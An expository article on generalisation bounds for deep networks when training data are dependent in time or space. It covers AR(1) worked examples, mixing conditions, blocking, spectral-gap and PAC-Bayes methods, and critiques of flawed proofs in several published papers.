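# Generalisation theory for deep networks when data are dependent in time or space

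## What a generalisation bound says and where its proof needs independence

Generalisation theory is the study of how well a model will perform on new data, given how well it performs on its training data. Its central results are generalisation bounds, which are inequalities that hold with high probability and cap the error on new data in terms of the training error, the number of examples and the flexibility of the model. Much recent work deals with deep networks, which have many layers of simple units with adjustable weights.

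Most of the theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Photographs picked at random from a large archive nearly satisfy this assumption. Hourly temperatures are dependent because a warm hour tends to follow another warm hour. The words of a book and soil samples from neighbouring fields are also dependent. Such dependence can make a long record less informative than its length suggests. It also invalidates the standard proofs, even when the record is still informative, so the failure of a proof is not by itself evidence that learning fails.

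### A small forecasting problem

Suppose a weather station records the temperature every hour as a deviation from the seasonal norm, scaled to have variance 1. A forecaster predicts the next value from the current value, $z$, with the rule $f_a(z) = az$, and chooses $a$ between −1 and 1. The set of these rules is the hypothesis class. For a deep network, the hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a network of a given size can compute as its weights vary.

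Suppose also that the temperatures follow a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1) process, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus new noise:

$$z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Take $\rho = 0.8$. For the variance of $z$ to stay at 1, the noise must have variance $1-\rho^2 = 0.36$. The forecast error of rule $f_a$ is $(\rho - a)z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, so its expected square, the true error of the rule, is

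$$L(f_a) = 0.36 + (0.8 - a)^2.$$

No rule can do better than $a = 0.8$, which leaves only the noise. Suppose training on a short record picks $a = 0.7$, and the average squared error on that record, called the training error and written $\hat L(f_a)$, is 0.34. The true error is 0.37. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, 0.03, and the excess risk is the true error minus the lowest achievable error, 0.01. A rule with a small gap can still forecast poorly. For example, the rule $a = 0$ may have a training error very near its true error of 1.

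The problem is realisable, meaning that the class contains the true regression function, $0.8z$. If the forecaster could only choose $a$ up to 0.5, the best rule in the class would have an error of 0.45. Excess risk over that rule would then be 0.09 lower than excess risk over the best possible predictor, and authors differ on which of the two they bound.

If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every rule in the class at once, the rule with the lowest training error has an excess risk of at most $2\varepsilon$, meaning that its true error is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the best in the class. This is because training error and true error differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for the chosen rule and by at most $\varepsilon$ for the best one. So much of the theory therefore aims at bounds that hold for the whole class simultaneously.

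Real forecasters use more than one past value. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) uses the usual setup, in which the input is a window of the last $q$ values and the target is the next value, so a series of length $N$ gives $N-q$ examples. With $q = 32$, consecutive examples share all but one of their values, so the examples would be dependent even if the series were independent noise.

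### The proof for independent data

The i.i.d. argument starts from a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its losses $W_1,\dots,W_n$ on the $n$ examples are random numbers, and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality controls how far such an average strays. In the form that Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, gives, for independent $W_i$ with values between $a_i$ and $b_i$,

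$$P\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_i - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}W_i > \varepsilon\right\} \le \exp\left(\frac{-2n^2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. With 4,096 examples, the average loss exceeds its expectation by more than 0.019 at most 5% of the time. Unbounded squared errors need clipping, or an assumption about their tails, before the inequality applies. The proof uses independence at the start, when it takes the exponential of the sum and replaces the expected value of a product with the product of the expected values, a step that is generally invalid for dependent losses.

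Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the rule that training selects, because training selects it for its low losses on these same examples. If the class has $M$ members, one can add up the $M$ failure probabilities, which adds a term $\log M$ to the $\log(1/\delta)$ in the bound, where $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability. Even the one-parameter class above has infinitely many members, so this sum gives no useful bound for it.

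The standard way round this brings in a second sample $S'$, the ghost sample, with the same distribution as the training sample $S$ and independent of it. The name reflects the fact that nobody has to draw it, as the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains: it exists only inside the proof. The true error of a rule equals its expected error on the ghost sample. Jensen's inequality, which here lets the expectation move outside the supremum, then gives the form found in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

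$$\mathbb{E}_S \sup_f \left|L(f)-\hat L_S(f)\right| \le \mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\sup_f\left|\hat L_{S'}(f)-\hat L_S(f)\right|.$$

This is useful because the right-hand side depends only on how the rules behave on $2n$ points, so two rules that agree on those points count as one. The step needs the two samples to be independent of each other, but the points within each sample can be dependent, so a second, independent copy of a whole time series would work just as well.

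Trouble for time series comes with the next step, symmetrisation. For each $i$, toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails, swap the $i$-th training example with the $i$-th ghost example. When all $2n$ examples are i.i.d., the swaps leave their joint distribution exactly as it was. A swap changes the sign of the $i$-th difference in losses, so one may multiply every difference by a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm1$ without altering the expectation. The triangle inequality then splits the expression into two identical halves, one per sample, and each half is the Rademacher complexity of the class. For a class of functions $f$ (in this application, the losses of the rules), its definition is

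$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\right|.$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of the class can match a random pattern of pluses and minuses. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) distinguishes the empirical version, for one sample, from the population version, which averages over samples. For i.i.d. data, the expected value of the largest generalisation gap over the class is at most $2\mathfrak{R}_n$.

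Swapping observations between two independent copies of a dependent series changes the distribution. If hour 3 of one record moves into the other, it no longer resembles the hours 2 and 4 now next to it. Deb and Mukherjee (2024), in *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of exchangeability, the property that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. McDonald and Shalizi (2011), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, also note that an independent copy of the series does not supply the necessary symmetry.

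The conclusion can fail badly, as it does for a coin lying on a table. The coin starts on a random side, and at each step someone turns it over with probability one in a million. The hypothesis class has two rules, "always heads" and "always tails", each with a true error of one half. In 4,096 readings the coin almost certainly never turns, so one rule has a training error of 0 and the other a training error of 1, and the gap between training and true error is 0.5 for both. The Rademacher complexity is only about 0.0125, because the random signs average out over 4,096 terms even if the readings don't, so the i.i.d. inequality would cap the expected gap at 0.025.

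Lauer claims bounds of the i.i.d. form for dependent data with no penalty for the dependence, as do McDonald and Shalizi. The coin is a counterexample to both claims. Lauer's mistake is to introduce random signs when each difference in losses has a symmetric distribution only on its own. The random signs require all the differences to be jointly symmetric.

The last step is to turn the bound on the expected gap into one that holds with high probability. If every loss is at most $b$ in absolute value, replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most $2b/n$. McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a tail bound. Its proof reveals the examples one by one and tracks the expected value of the largest gap given the examples seen so far. When the examples are independent, each new one changes this expectation by at most $2b/n$, because the distribution of the remaining examples stays the same.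 When they are dependent, a single example can also change the distribution of all the later ones, so the expectation can move much further, as it does after the first look at the coin on the table.

Put together, the steps give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every rule in the class at once,

$$\left|L(f)-\hat L(f)\right| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_n + b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $b=1$, $n=4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.038. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) wrote the whole argument in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference, so they had to state each assumption at the step that uses it. They needed i.i.d. data for symmetrisation but only independence for McDiarmid's inequality. A theory for dependent data therefore has to replace the concentration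 inequalities and the exchange of examples, but it can keep the ghost sample and the rest of the proof.

### Measuring the capacity of a network

The calculation of capacity also holds for dependent data. For linear rules $x \mapsto \langle w,x\rangle$, with weights of length at most $W$ and inputs of length at most $X$, Sonoda and colleagues verified the classical bound $XW/\sqrt n$ on the empirical Rademacher complexity. The proof expands a square, and the cross terms vanish because the random *signs* are independent of each other. It assumes nothing about how the inputs were drawn, so the bound holds for 4,096 consecutive temperatures as well as for 4,096 random ones. Dependence among the inputs breaks the link between this complexity and the generalisation gap.

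There are two main ways to measure the capacity of deep networks. The older one uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For networks, this grows with the number of weights. The other limits the size of the weights rather than their number. In Gahtan and Bronstein's temporal convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a series, the norm of a layer is the sum of the lengths of its filters, each treated as a vector of weights. The capacity bound then contains the product of all the layers' norm limits.

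Both measures tend to give very large numbers, even for i.i.d. data. A network with enough weights to fit any labelling of its training points has a Rademacher complexity of about one half for the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). Twice that is 1, and no error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Products of norms do not depend on the number of weights, but they grow quickly with depth. Ten layers with a norm limit of 2 each give a product of 1,024, and dividing by $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ leaves 16, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Bringing that ratio below 1 would take more than a million independent examples, even without the other factors in the bound.

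Gahtan and Bronstein note that bounds based on parameter counts can be loose for networks with more weights than the data could determine, and present their own norm-based bounds as a conservative baseline. For deep networks, such theorems are useful mostly for showing how the bound changes with the sample size, the depth and, for dependent data, the strength of the dependence, since the bound's numerical value is rarely usable as a guarantee.

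### What a dependent observation is worth

The strength of the dependence has a simple meaning in the AR(1) process. Values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. With variance 1, the variance of the average of $N$ consecutive values is the sum of all pairwise correlations divided by $N^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{s,t}\rho^{|s-t|} = \frac1N\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac kN\right)\rho^k\right].$$

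The factor $1-k/N$ appears because a series of length $N$ contains only $N-k$ pairs at distance $k$. In a long series it is close to 1 for every lag at which $\rho^k$ is not negligible. The geometric series then adds up to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and the bracket becomes

$$1+\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The average of $n$ independent values would have variance $1/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean as precisely:

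$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.2$, 4,096 points are equivalent to about 2,731 independent ones. At $\rho=0.8$ they are equivalent to about 455, one ninth of the total, and the standard error of the mean is three times what it would be for independent data. (Leaving out the factor $1-k/N$ changes the figure of 455 by about 0.1%.) When $\rho$ is negative, high values tend to alternate with low ones, so errors cancel and the formula gives more than $N$. At $\rho=-0.5$, each observation is equivalent to three independent ones.

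Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, trace this idea to work on turbulence by Taylor in 1921 and Keller in 1935, who took $N/2L$ as the number of independent values, where $L$ is the area under the correlation curve. For the curve $0.8^{\tau}$ that area is 4.48, so independent observations are about 8.96 steps apart, close to the 9 that the discrete formula gives.

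The same arithmetic shows that symmetrisation can fail on an ordinary series, even when the class contains only the function $f(z)=z$. Multiplying the values by random signs removes all the correlations from the sum above and leaves a variance of $1/N$. For a long Gaussian AR(1) series at $\rho=0.8$, the expected deviation of the mean is therefore three times $\mathfrak{R}_N$, whereas the i.i.d. theorem bounds it by twice $\mathfrak{R}_N$. For this class, the inequality is false when $\rho$ exceeds 0.6.

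The effective sample size depends on which quantity is averaged, though. Estimating the variance, or the true error of the rule that always forecasts zero, means averaging the squares $z_t^2$. In a Gaussian series, the squares of two values with correlation $r$ have correlation $r^2$, so $\rho^2$ replaces $\rho$ in the formula and the factor becomes $(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.8$ this is about 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the mean. The squared errors of the best forecaster, $a=\rho$, are the squares of the noise terms $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which are independent, so the effective sample size for their average is the full number of errors.

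| Average over a Gaussian AR(1) series of 4,096 points | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The values themselves | 2,731 | 455 |
| Their squares | 3,781 | 899 |
| Squared one-step errors of the best forecaster | 4,095 | 4,095 |

(The last row has 4,095 because the first value has no predecessor to forecast it from.)

Bretherton and colleagues found the same ambiguity in maps of atmospheric pressure patterns. Their effective number of independent spatial patterns depends on how one weights the stations and combines their values. Rescaling every uncorrelated component of the field to equal variance makes this number equal the number of stations, however strongly the stations' values are correlated. They advised great caution with this rescaling because it gives components that are mostly measurement error as much weight as the dominant ones.

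This complicates uniform bounds, which cover the losses of all rules in a class at once, because each rule has its own effective sample size. In the temperature example, the effective sample size is 899 for the rule $a=0$ and 4,095 for the rule $a=0.8$. A proof that assumes the worst correlation in the series for every rule may be far too pessimistic about the good rules, which are the ones that matter.

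### Stationarity and mixing

The calculation above used the exact correlations of one process. General theorems need assumptions that cover many processes, and the first is usually stationarity. McDonald and Shalizi call a sequence stationary when the joint distribution of any stretch, $Y_t,\dots,Y_{t+i}$, is the same for every starting time $t$. An AR(1) process with $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1 is stationary if it starts from its long-run distribution, but a series with a warming trend is not stationary. Every example in a stationary sequence has the same distribution, so the true error is well defined, but stationarity does not limit how strongly the examples depend on each other.

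Ergodicity further guarantees that averages over a single run converge to the expected value as the run grows infinitely long, but it gives no rate of convergence. The coin on the table is both stationary and ergodic. It shows heads half the time over billions of steps, but this does not limit how far the average of 4,096 readings can be from one half.

Mixing conditions supply the missing rate. They require events that depend only on the series up to some time to become nearly independent, as $k$ grows, of events that depend only on the series from $k$ steps later onwards. Bradley (2005) surveys the many versions in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions*, and three matter most here. Below, $A$ denotes a past event and $B$ a future one.

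- The alpha-mixing coefficient $\alpha(k)$ is the largest possible value of $|P(A\cap B)-P(A)P(B)|$.
- The beta-mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$ is the largest possible value of $\frac12\sum_{i,j}|P(A_i\cap B_j)-P(A_i)P(B_j)|$, where the $A_i$ divide up all possible pasts and the $B_j$ all possible futures. Equivalently, it is the total variation distance (the largest disagreement about the probability of any event) between the true joint distribution of past and future and the one they would have if they were independent.
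- The phi-mixing coefficient $\phi(k)$ is the largest possible value of $|P(B\mid A)-P(B)|$ over past events $A$ with positive probability.

A process is alpha-, beta- or phi-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero. Since $2\alpha(k)\le\beta(k)\le\phi(k)$, phi-mixing implies beta-mixing and beta-mixing implies alpha-mixing, but neither converse holds. Learning theory usually assumes beta-mixing. The beta coefficient measures dependence in total variation distance, so a proof can replace well-separated stretches of a series with independent ones and bound the resulting error. This technique is called blocking.

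If the coin turns over with probability $p$ at each step, then $2\alpha(k)=\beta(k)=\phi(k)=\frac12(1-2p)^k$, so it mixes exponentially fast by all three measures. But when $p$ is one in a million, the coefficients take about 347,000 steps to halve. The strength of a bound that assumes exponential mixing therefore depends on the rate of decay as well as its exponential form.

The Gaussian AR(1) process satisfies some mixing conditions but not others. Two inequalities in Bradley's survey together imply that $\alpha(k)$ lies between $|\rho|^k/2\pi$ and $|\rho|^k/4$. At $\rho=0.8$ and a distance of 20 steps, that is between 0.0018 and 0.0029. The beta coefficients also fall exponentially, and for $\rho=0.8$ Gahtan and Bronstein use a decay like $e^{-0.22k}$, or about $0.8^k$.

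But the process is not phi-mixing for any $\rho$ other than zero. Bradley reports a theorem of Ibragimov that a stationary Gaussian sequence is phi-mixing only if values beyond some fixed distance are exactly independent. This is because $\phi$ takes the worst case over all past events, however improbable. If the current value is 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, the expected value twenty steps later is still more than 11 standard deviations above it, and events that normally have almost no chance are nearly certain. Such a start practically never occurs, so it contributes almost nothing to $\alpha$ or $\beta$. A theorem that assumes phi-mixing therefore excludes the simplest Gaussian model of dependence.

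Forecasting with windows delays the decay of dependence between examples. If each example covers a window of $q$ past values and the next one, examples fewer than $q$ steps apart overlap, so mixing of the raw series can help only beyond that distance. Gahtan and Bronstein bound the beta coefficient of the examples at distance $k>q$ by the coefficient of the raw series at distance $k-q$.

### Stationary risk and conditional risk

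So far, "true error" has meant the stationary risk, which is the expected loss on a new draw, independent of the training data, from the long-run distribution. A forecaster often cares instead about the conditional risk, which is the expected loss on the next observations of the *same* series, given its recorded past.

In the temperature example the two are easy to compare. If the last recorded value is $z_N$, the conditional risk of rule $f_a$ for the next hour is

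$$0.36+(0.8-a)^2 z_N^2,$$

while its stationary risk is $0.36+(0.8-a)^2$. For $a=0.7$ the stationary risk is 0.37. After an exceptionally warm hour, with $z_N=3$, the conditional risk is 0.45, and for the rule that always forecasts zero it is 6.12 against a stationary risk of 1. After a perfectly normal hour, with $z_N=0$, every rule in the class has the same conditional risk of 0.36. Averaging over all possible values of $z_N$ gives the stationary risk back.

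For i.i.d. data, the next example has the same distribution whatever came before, so the expected loss given the past equals the unconditional expected loss for every rule and every loss function. With dependent data the two risks can still be equal for a particular rule (for $a=0.8$ both are 0.36, whatever $z_N$ is), but not for every rule and loss function.

McDonald and Shalizi point out that for a stationary and ergodic source, the average of the conditional risks over future steps converges to the stationary risk as the number of steps grows. In the example this happens quickly. Starting from $z_N=3$, the expected loss of the rule $a=0.7$ falls from 0.45 to 0.371 by the tenth forecast.

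The risk a theorem should bound depends on how the model will be used. Lauer gives the example of an engineer who learns a model of a machine from one recorded run and applies it after the machine has been reset. The training run no longer affects the machine's state, so stationary risk is the right measure. In contrast, someone who forecasts next week's flow in a river from forty years of its records is predicting the continuation of the same path. Even a tight bound on stationary risk does not determine how well the model will do next week.

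## Proofs that bound the gap between training error and true error

Most bounds on the generalisation gap for dependent data concern stationary risk, and most of their proofs use blocking. *Stability Bounds for Stationary ϕ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2010) traces the technique to Bernstein's 1927 work. Yu (1994) brought it into the theory of uniform bounds by coupling a dependent sequence to independent blocks, to which classical VC theory applies. Yu's rates depend on how fast the mixing coefficients fall. For example, if they fall slightly faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the largest gap over a VC class shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Meir (2000) applied blocking to time-series prediction, measuring capacity by covering numbers (the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class). *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh,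 2008) gave the first bounds of this kind based on Rademacher complexity.

### Blocking step by step

The simplest version keeps one example per block. Suppose there are $m$ examples from a stationary series and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

1. Choose a spacing $d$ and cut the examples into $B=\lfloor m/(d+1)\rfloor$ consecutive blocks of length $d+1$. Keep the first example of each block, called the anchor.
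2. Compare the anchors with $B$ independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping one anchor for an independent draw changes the joint distribution by at most $\beta(d+1)$ in total variation distance, because the anchor is $d+1$ steps away from the one before it. After $B-1$ such swaps the whole set is independent, so the total distance is at most $(B-1)\beta(d+1)$.
3. Apply the i.i.d. theorem to the independent draws. It gives a bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$.
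4. Carry the bound back to the anchors. Its failure is an event, and the probability of any event differs between the two sets by at most their total variation distance. For the anchors, the bound therefore fails with probability at most $\delta+(B-1)\beta(d+1)$.

In the form that Gahtan and Bronstein use, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta-(B-1)\beta(d+1)$,

$$\sup_f\left|L(f)-\hat L_{\text{anc}}(f)\right| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_B+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2B}},$$

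where $\hat L_{\text{anc}}$ is the average loss on the anchors and $\mathfrak{R}_B$ is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on $B$ independent examples. The random signs cause no trouble here, because symmetrisation takes place entirely among the independent draws.

A wider spacing makes the anchors more nearly independent but leaves fewer of them. With exponential mixing, the number of anchors falls only by a logarithmic factor. If $\beta(k)\le C_0e^{-c_0k}$, a spacing of $(\log m)/c_0$ brings $\beta(d+1)$ below $C_0/m$ and leaves about $c_0m/\log m$ anchors. For some processes, no spacing works. In the example of the coin on the table, even the first and last of 4,096 readings have a beta coefficient of about 0.496, so keeping just those two anchors adds almost one half to the failure probability. Blocking correctly gives no useful guarantee in this case.

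The failure probability also cannot fall below the coupling error, $(B-1)\beta(d+1)$. If this error is 1%, choosing a very small $\delta$ does not help, and only a wider spacing can reduce it.

### A bound for temporal convolutional networks

Gahtan and Bronstein combine this argument with a bound on the capacity of temporal convolutional networks. They assume that

- the series is stationary and its beta coefficients decay exponentially;
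- every input window, as a vector, has length at most $B_x$, and the targets have a fixed bound too;
- the network clips its outputs to a fixed range;
- the loss changes by at most $K$ times any change in the forecast;
- the product of the layers' norm limits is at most $R$.

For networks with $D$ layers and filters of width $p$, their theorem puts the largest gap between true error and anchor error at no more than

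$$C'KRB_x\sqrt{\frac{D\log(2p)}{B}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2B}},$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta-(B-1)\beta(d+1)$. The constant $C'$ is at most $8\sqrt2$, or about 11.3.

For the AR(1) series with $\rho=0.8$, windows of 32 values and about 18,000 examples, the beta coefficient of the raw series falls to $1/m$ at a distance of about 45 steps. The overlap between windows adds another 32, and the resulting spacing of 77 leaves about 230 anchors. Ignoring the overlap would have left about 390. For well-separated values of this Gaussian series, $\beta(k)$ is close to $0.8^k/\pi$, so the coupling error is only about 0.3%.

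At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is then about 0.27, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. With 18,000 independent examples it would be 0.03. For estimating the mean, the same series is worth about 2,000 independent values, so most of this loss comes from the proof and not from the data. (Some proofs avoid it under further assumptions, which a later section covers.)

The 0.27 term is larger than this argument requires. Its factor of 3 comes from bounds that measure complexity on the sample itself, such as one of Mohri and Rostamizadeh's 2008 theorems. The bound here uses expected complexity, so a factor of 1 would be enough and would reduce the term to about 0.09.

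The complexity term is the larger problem. If the series and forecasts are clipped at three standard deviations and the squared error is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this term is about $11R$ for a network with four layers and filters of width 3, so the bound is vacuous unless $R$ is below about 0.09. The networks in the paper have 32 filters per layer, all of which add to the layer's norm, so realistic values of $R$ are far larger. In the paper's experiments, the bound is orders of magnitude larger than the measured gaps.

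Those plotted bounds are not strict guarantees either. They assume bounded data, but a Gaussian series is unbounded, and the calculation sets $B_x$ to $\sqrt{32}$ times the standard deviation, which many windows exceed.

The proof of the capacity bound also contains a mistake. One step assumes that a layer can increase the length of its input vector by at most a factor equal to the layer's norm. A single filter with three weights of 1 has norm $\sqrt3$, but it roughly triples the length of a long constant signal. Gahtan and Bronstein give this example in a later remark, without connecting it to the earlier step. Accounting for it can add a factor of $\sqrt p$ per layer, where $p$ is the filter width, or 9 in total for four layers of width 3. The blocking part of the theorem is sound, but the claim that the bound depends on filter width only through $\log(2p)$ remains unproved.

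### From the anchors to the whole training set

The theorem applies to the average loss on the 230 anchors, whereas training minimises the average loss on all 18,000 examples. Because the bound holds for every network in the class at once, one can train on all the examples, then compute the anchor loss and apply the bound to it. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the training loss is close to the true error. The only general result that Gahtan and Bronstein prove about the two losses is that they differ by at most $1-B/m$, which is 0.987 here. They suggest that averaging losses within blocks might close this difference.

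Mohri and Rostamizadeh's 2008 proof had already done this. It cuts the sample into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ consecutive examples and assigns them alternately to two halves, so that within each half a gap of $a$ examples separates neighbouring blocks. The training error is the average of the errors on the two halves. If a rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than $\varepsilon$, it must also exceed the error on at least one half by more than $\varepsilon$. Both halves have the same distribution, so it is enough to bound the failure probability for one half and double it.

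Within that half, the coupling replaces the $\mu$ blocks with independent ones. Each block keeps its internal dependence, and the proof treats it as a single example whose loss is the average over its members. McDiarmid's inequality then applies, because changing one block moves the overall average by at most $1/\mu$. Symmetrisation applies too, because it swaps whole blocks. A convexity argument finally shows that the complexity of the block averages is no greater than that of $\mu$ independent single examples. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every rule at once,

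$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+2\mathfrak{R}_\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the full training error. In the example above, blocks of 77 give $\mu=116$, and the last term is about 0.13 at 95% confidence. With a correct capacity bound for convolutional networks, this theorem would cover the loss that training minimises, and its complexity term would be only about $\sqrt2$ times that of the anchor version. The averaging does not improve precision, though, because each block of 77 examples still counts as one.

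*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) still uses blocking to analyse over-parametrised networks (those with more weights than the data could determine) trained by gradient descent. The distance in the proof is $(\log n)^2$, about 96 steps for 18,000 examples. This choice does not require knowing the rate $c_0$, because $(\log n)^2$ exceeds $(\log n)/c_0$ once $n$ is large enough, whatever $c_0$ is. For the coin on the table, $\log n$ would have to exceed 500,000.

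By contrast, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps every constant explicit. For a process that switches between states with fixed probabilities, it bounds $\beta(k)$ by a constant times $|\lambda_2|^k$, where $\lambda_2$ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. Anyone who knows the matrix can then calculate how many blocks the bound leaves. For the coin, $\lambda_2$ is $1-2p$.

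### Markov chains and the spectral gap

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends on the past only through the current state. For such processes, the spectral gap can replace mixing coefficients. In the simplest case, the gap is $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest correlation between any function of the current state and any function of the next one. For the AR(1) process, $\lambda=|\rho|$, so the gap is 0.2 at $\rho=0.8$.

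*Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* (Truong, 2022) uses the Markov chain's spectral gap, $1-\lambda$, to bound the error rate of deep classifiers. The bound is the sum of a margin loss on the training data (which also penalises correct answers given with little confidence), a capacity term that contains a product over layers, and two terms of order $1/\sqrt n$ that grow as the chain mixes more slowly. Dependence does not enlarge the capacity term. The key lemma adds a separate correction to the usual symmetrisation inequality. For losses between 0 and 1 and a chain that starts in its long-run distribution, this correction is $\sqrt{2/(n(1-\lambda))}$.

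This lemma is false. A counterexample is a chain with a billion states that stays where it is with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to a random state, with all states equally likely. In a billion steps it visits about a million of them. Suppose the class contains every function with values 0 and 1. The function that equals 1 on exactly the visited states has a sample average of 1 and a true average of about 0.001, so the gap is about 0.999. But the chain spends about 1,000 steps at each stop, and random signs mostly cancel within a stop, so twice the Rademacher complexity is only about 0.022. With the correction of 0.0014, the lemma would cap the expected gap at about 0.024. Truong's general theorem fails on the same chain, and the network bound has no proof because it depends on the lemma.

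Do, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *A Generalization Bound of Deep Neural Networks for Dependent Data*, make a similar mistake in a different setting. They let the distribution of the examples drift towards that of the test data, and they assume phi-mixing. Their bound is

$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+2\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mu_i+3\Delta_n\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \Delta_n=1+2\sum_{k=1}^n\phi(k),$$

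where $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n$ is the empirical Rademacher complexity and $\mu_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of example $i$ and the target distribution. They then insert a known capacity bound for feed-forward networks, based on the norms of the weight matrices.

The drift term is sound and can be small. If $\mu_i=1/\sqrt i$, it adds about $2/\sqrt n$. The last term comes from a valid extension of McDiarmid's inequality to phi-mixing sequences. But the proof also attaches an independent random sign to each pair of examples, the same step that undermines Lauer's argument. The billion-state chain is a counterexample to the result, since the bound would limit the gap to about 0.28 at 95% confidence. Because phi-mixing implies beta-mixing, a blocking argument could replace the faulty step, though it would reduce the effective sample size, as blocking usually does.

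The spectral gap does work for one rule fixed in advance. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025) extends it to many rules without random signs, using a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws its rule from a probability distribution that may depend on the data. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the capacity of the class. This divergence measures how far the distribution has moved from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data.

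Independence gives way here to an inequality for averages over Markov chains that depends on the pseudo-spectral gap. If $r_k$ is the largest correlation between a function of the current state and a function of the state $k$ steps later, this gap is

$$\gamma_{ps}=\max_{k\ge1}\frac{1-r_k^2}{k}.$$

In the bound, $n\gamma_{ps}$ plays the role of the sample size. For the AR(1) process Karagulyan and Alquier show that $\gamma_{ps}=1-\rho^2$. At $\rho=0.8$ this is 0.36, so 18,000 single values count as 6,480. The bound covers this process even though it is not phi-mixing, because a correlation averages over all states and gives little weight to extreme ones. (Truong's bound contains a mixing time that takes the worst starting state, and for the Gaussian AR(1) process that time is infinite.)

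Windows reduce the advantage considerably. If the state is a window of 32 values plus its target, states up to 32 steps apart share at least one value, so $r_k=1$ for those lags and $r_k=0.8^{k-32}$ for longer ones. The maximum, at a lag of 38 or 39, is only about 0.0245. The 18,000 examples then count as about 440, roughly twice the number of anchors that blocking leaves.

Karagulyan and Alquier also estimate the pseudo-spectral gap from the data and account for the error of the estimate, which gives the first PAC-Bayes bound for Markov chains without unknown constants. This works for chains with finitely many states. Infinite state spaces need a specific model, such as an AR(1) process with known noise variance. Even then, it takes about a million observations at $\rho=0.8$ to certify the pseudo-spectral gap to within 50% at 95% confidence.

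### Stability of the training procedure

All the arguments so far except PAC-Bayes need a bound that holds for every rule in the class. Algorithmic stability arguments instead use a property of the training procedure. A procedure has uniform stability $\kappa$ if removing any one training example changes the loss of the resulting rule, on any test example, by at most $\kappa$. For i.i.d. data, a small $\kappa$ limits the generalisation gap, because a rule that barely depends on a training example cannot fit that example much more closely than a new one.

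The i.i.d. proof exchanges a training example for a fresh one, which dependence again rules out. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010) instead delete the example's neighbours. Removing $b$ examples changes the loss by at most $b\kappa$. The example is then $b$ steps away from the remaining data, so the proof can use the blocking lemma to treat it as independent of them, adding a mixing term to the bound. Unlike the usual form of blocking, this method uses a few pieces of unequal length and still trains on nearly the whole sample.

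The same device reaches the conditional risk. Compare the expected loss on the next observation, given the whole record, with the expected loss on an independent observation when training leaves out the last $b$ examples. For phi-mixing data and losses between 0 and 1, the two differ by at most

$$b\kappa+\phi(b).$$

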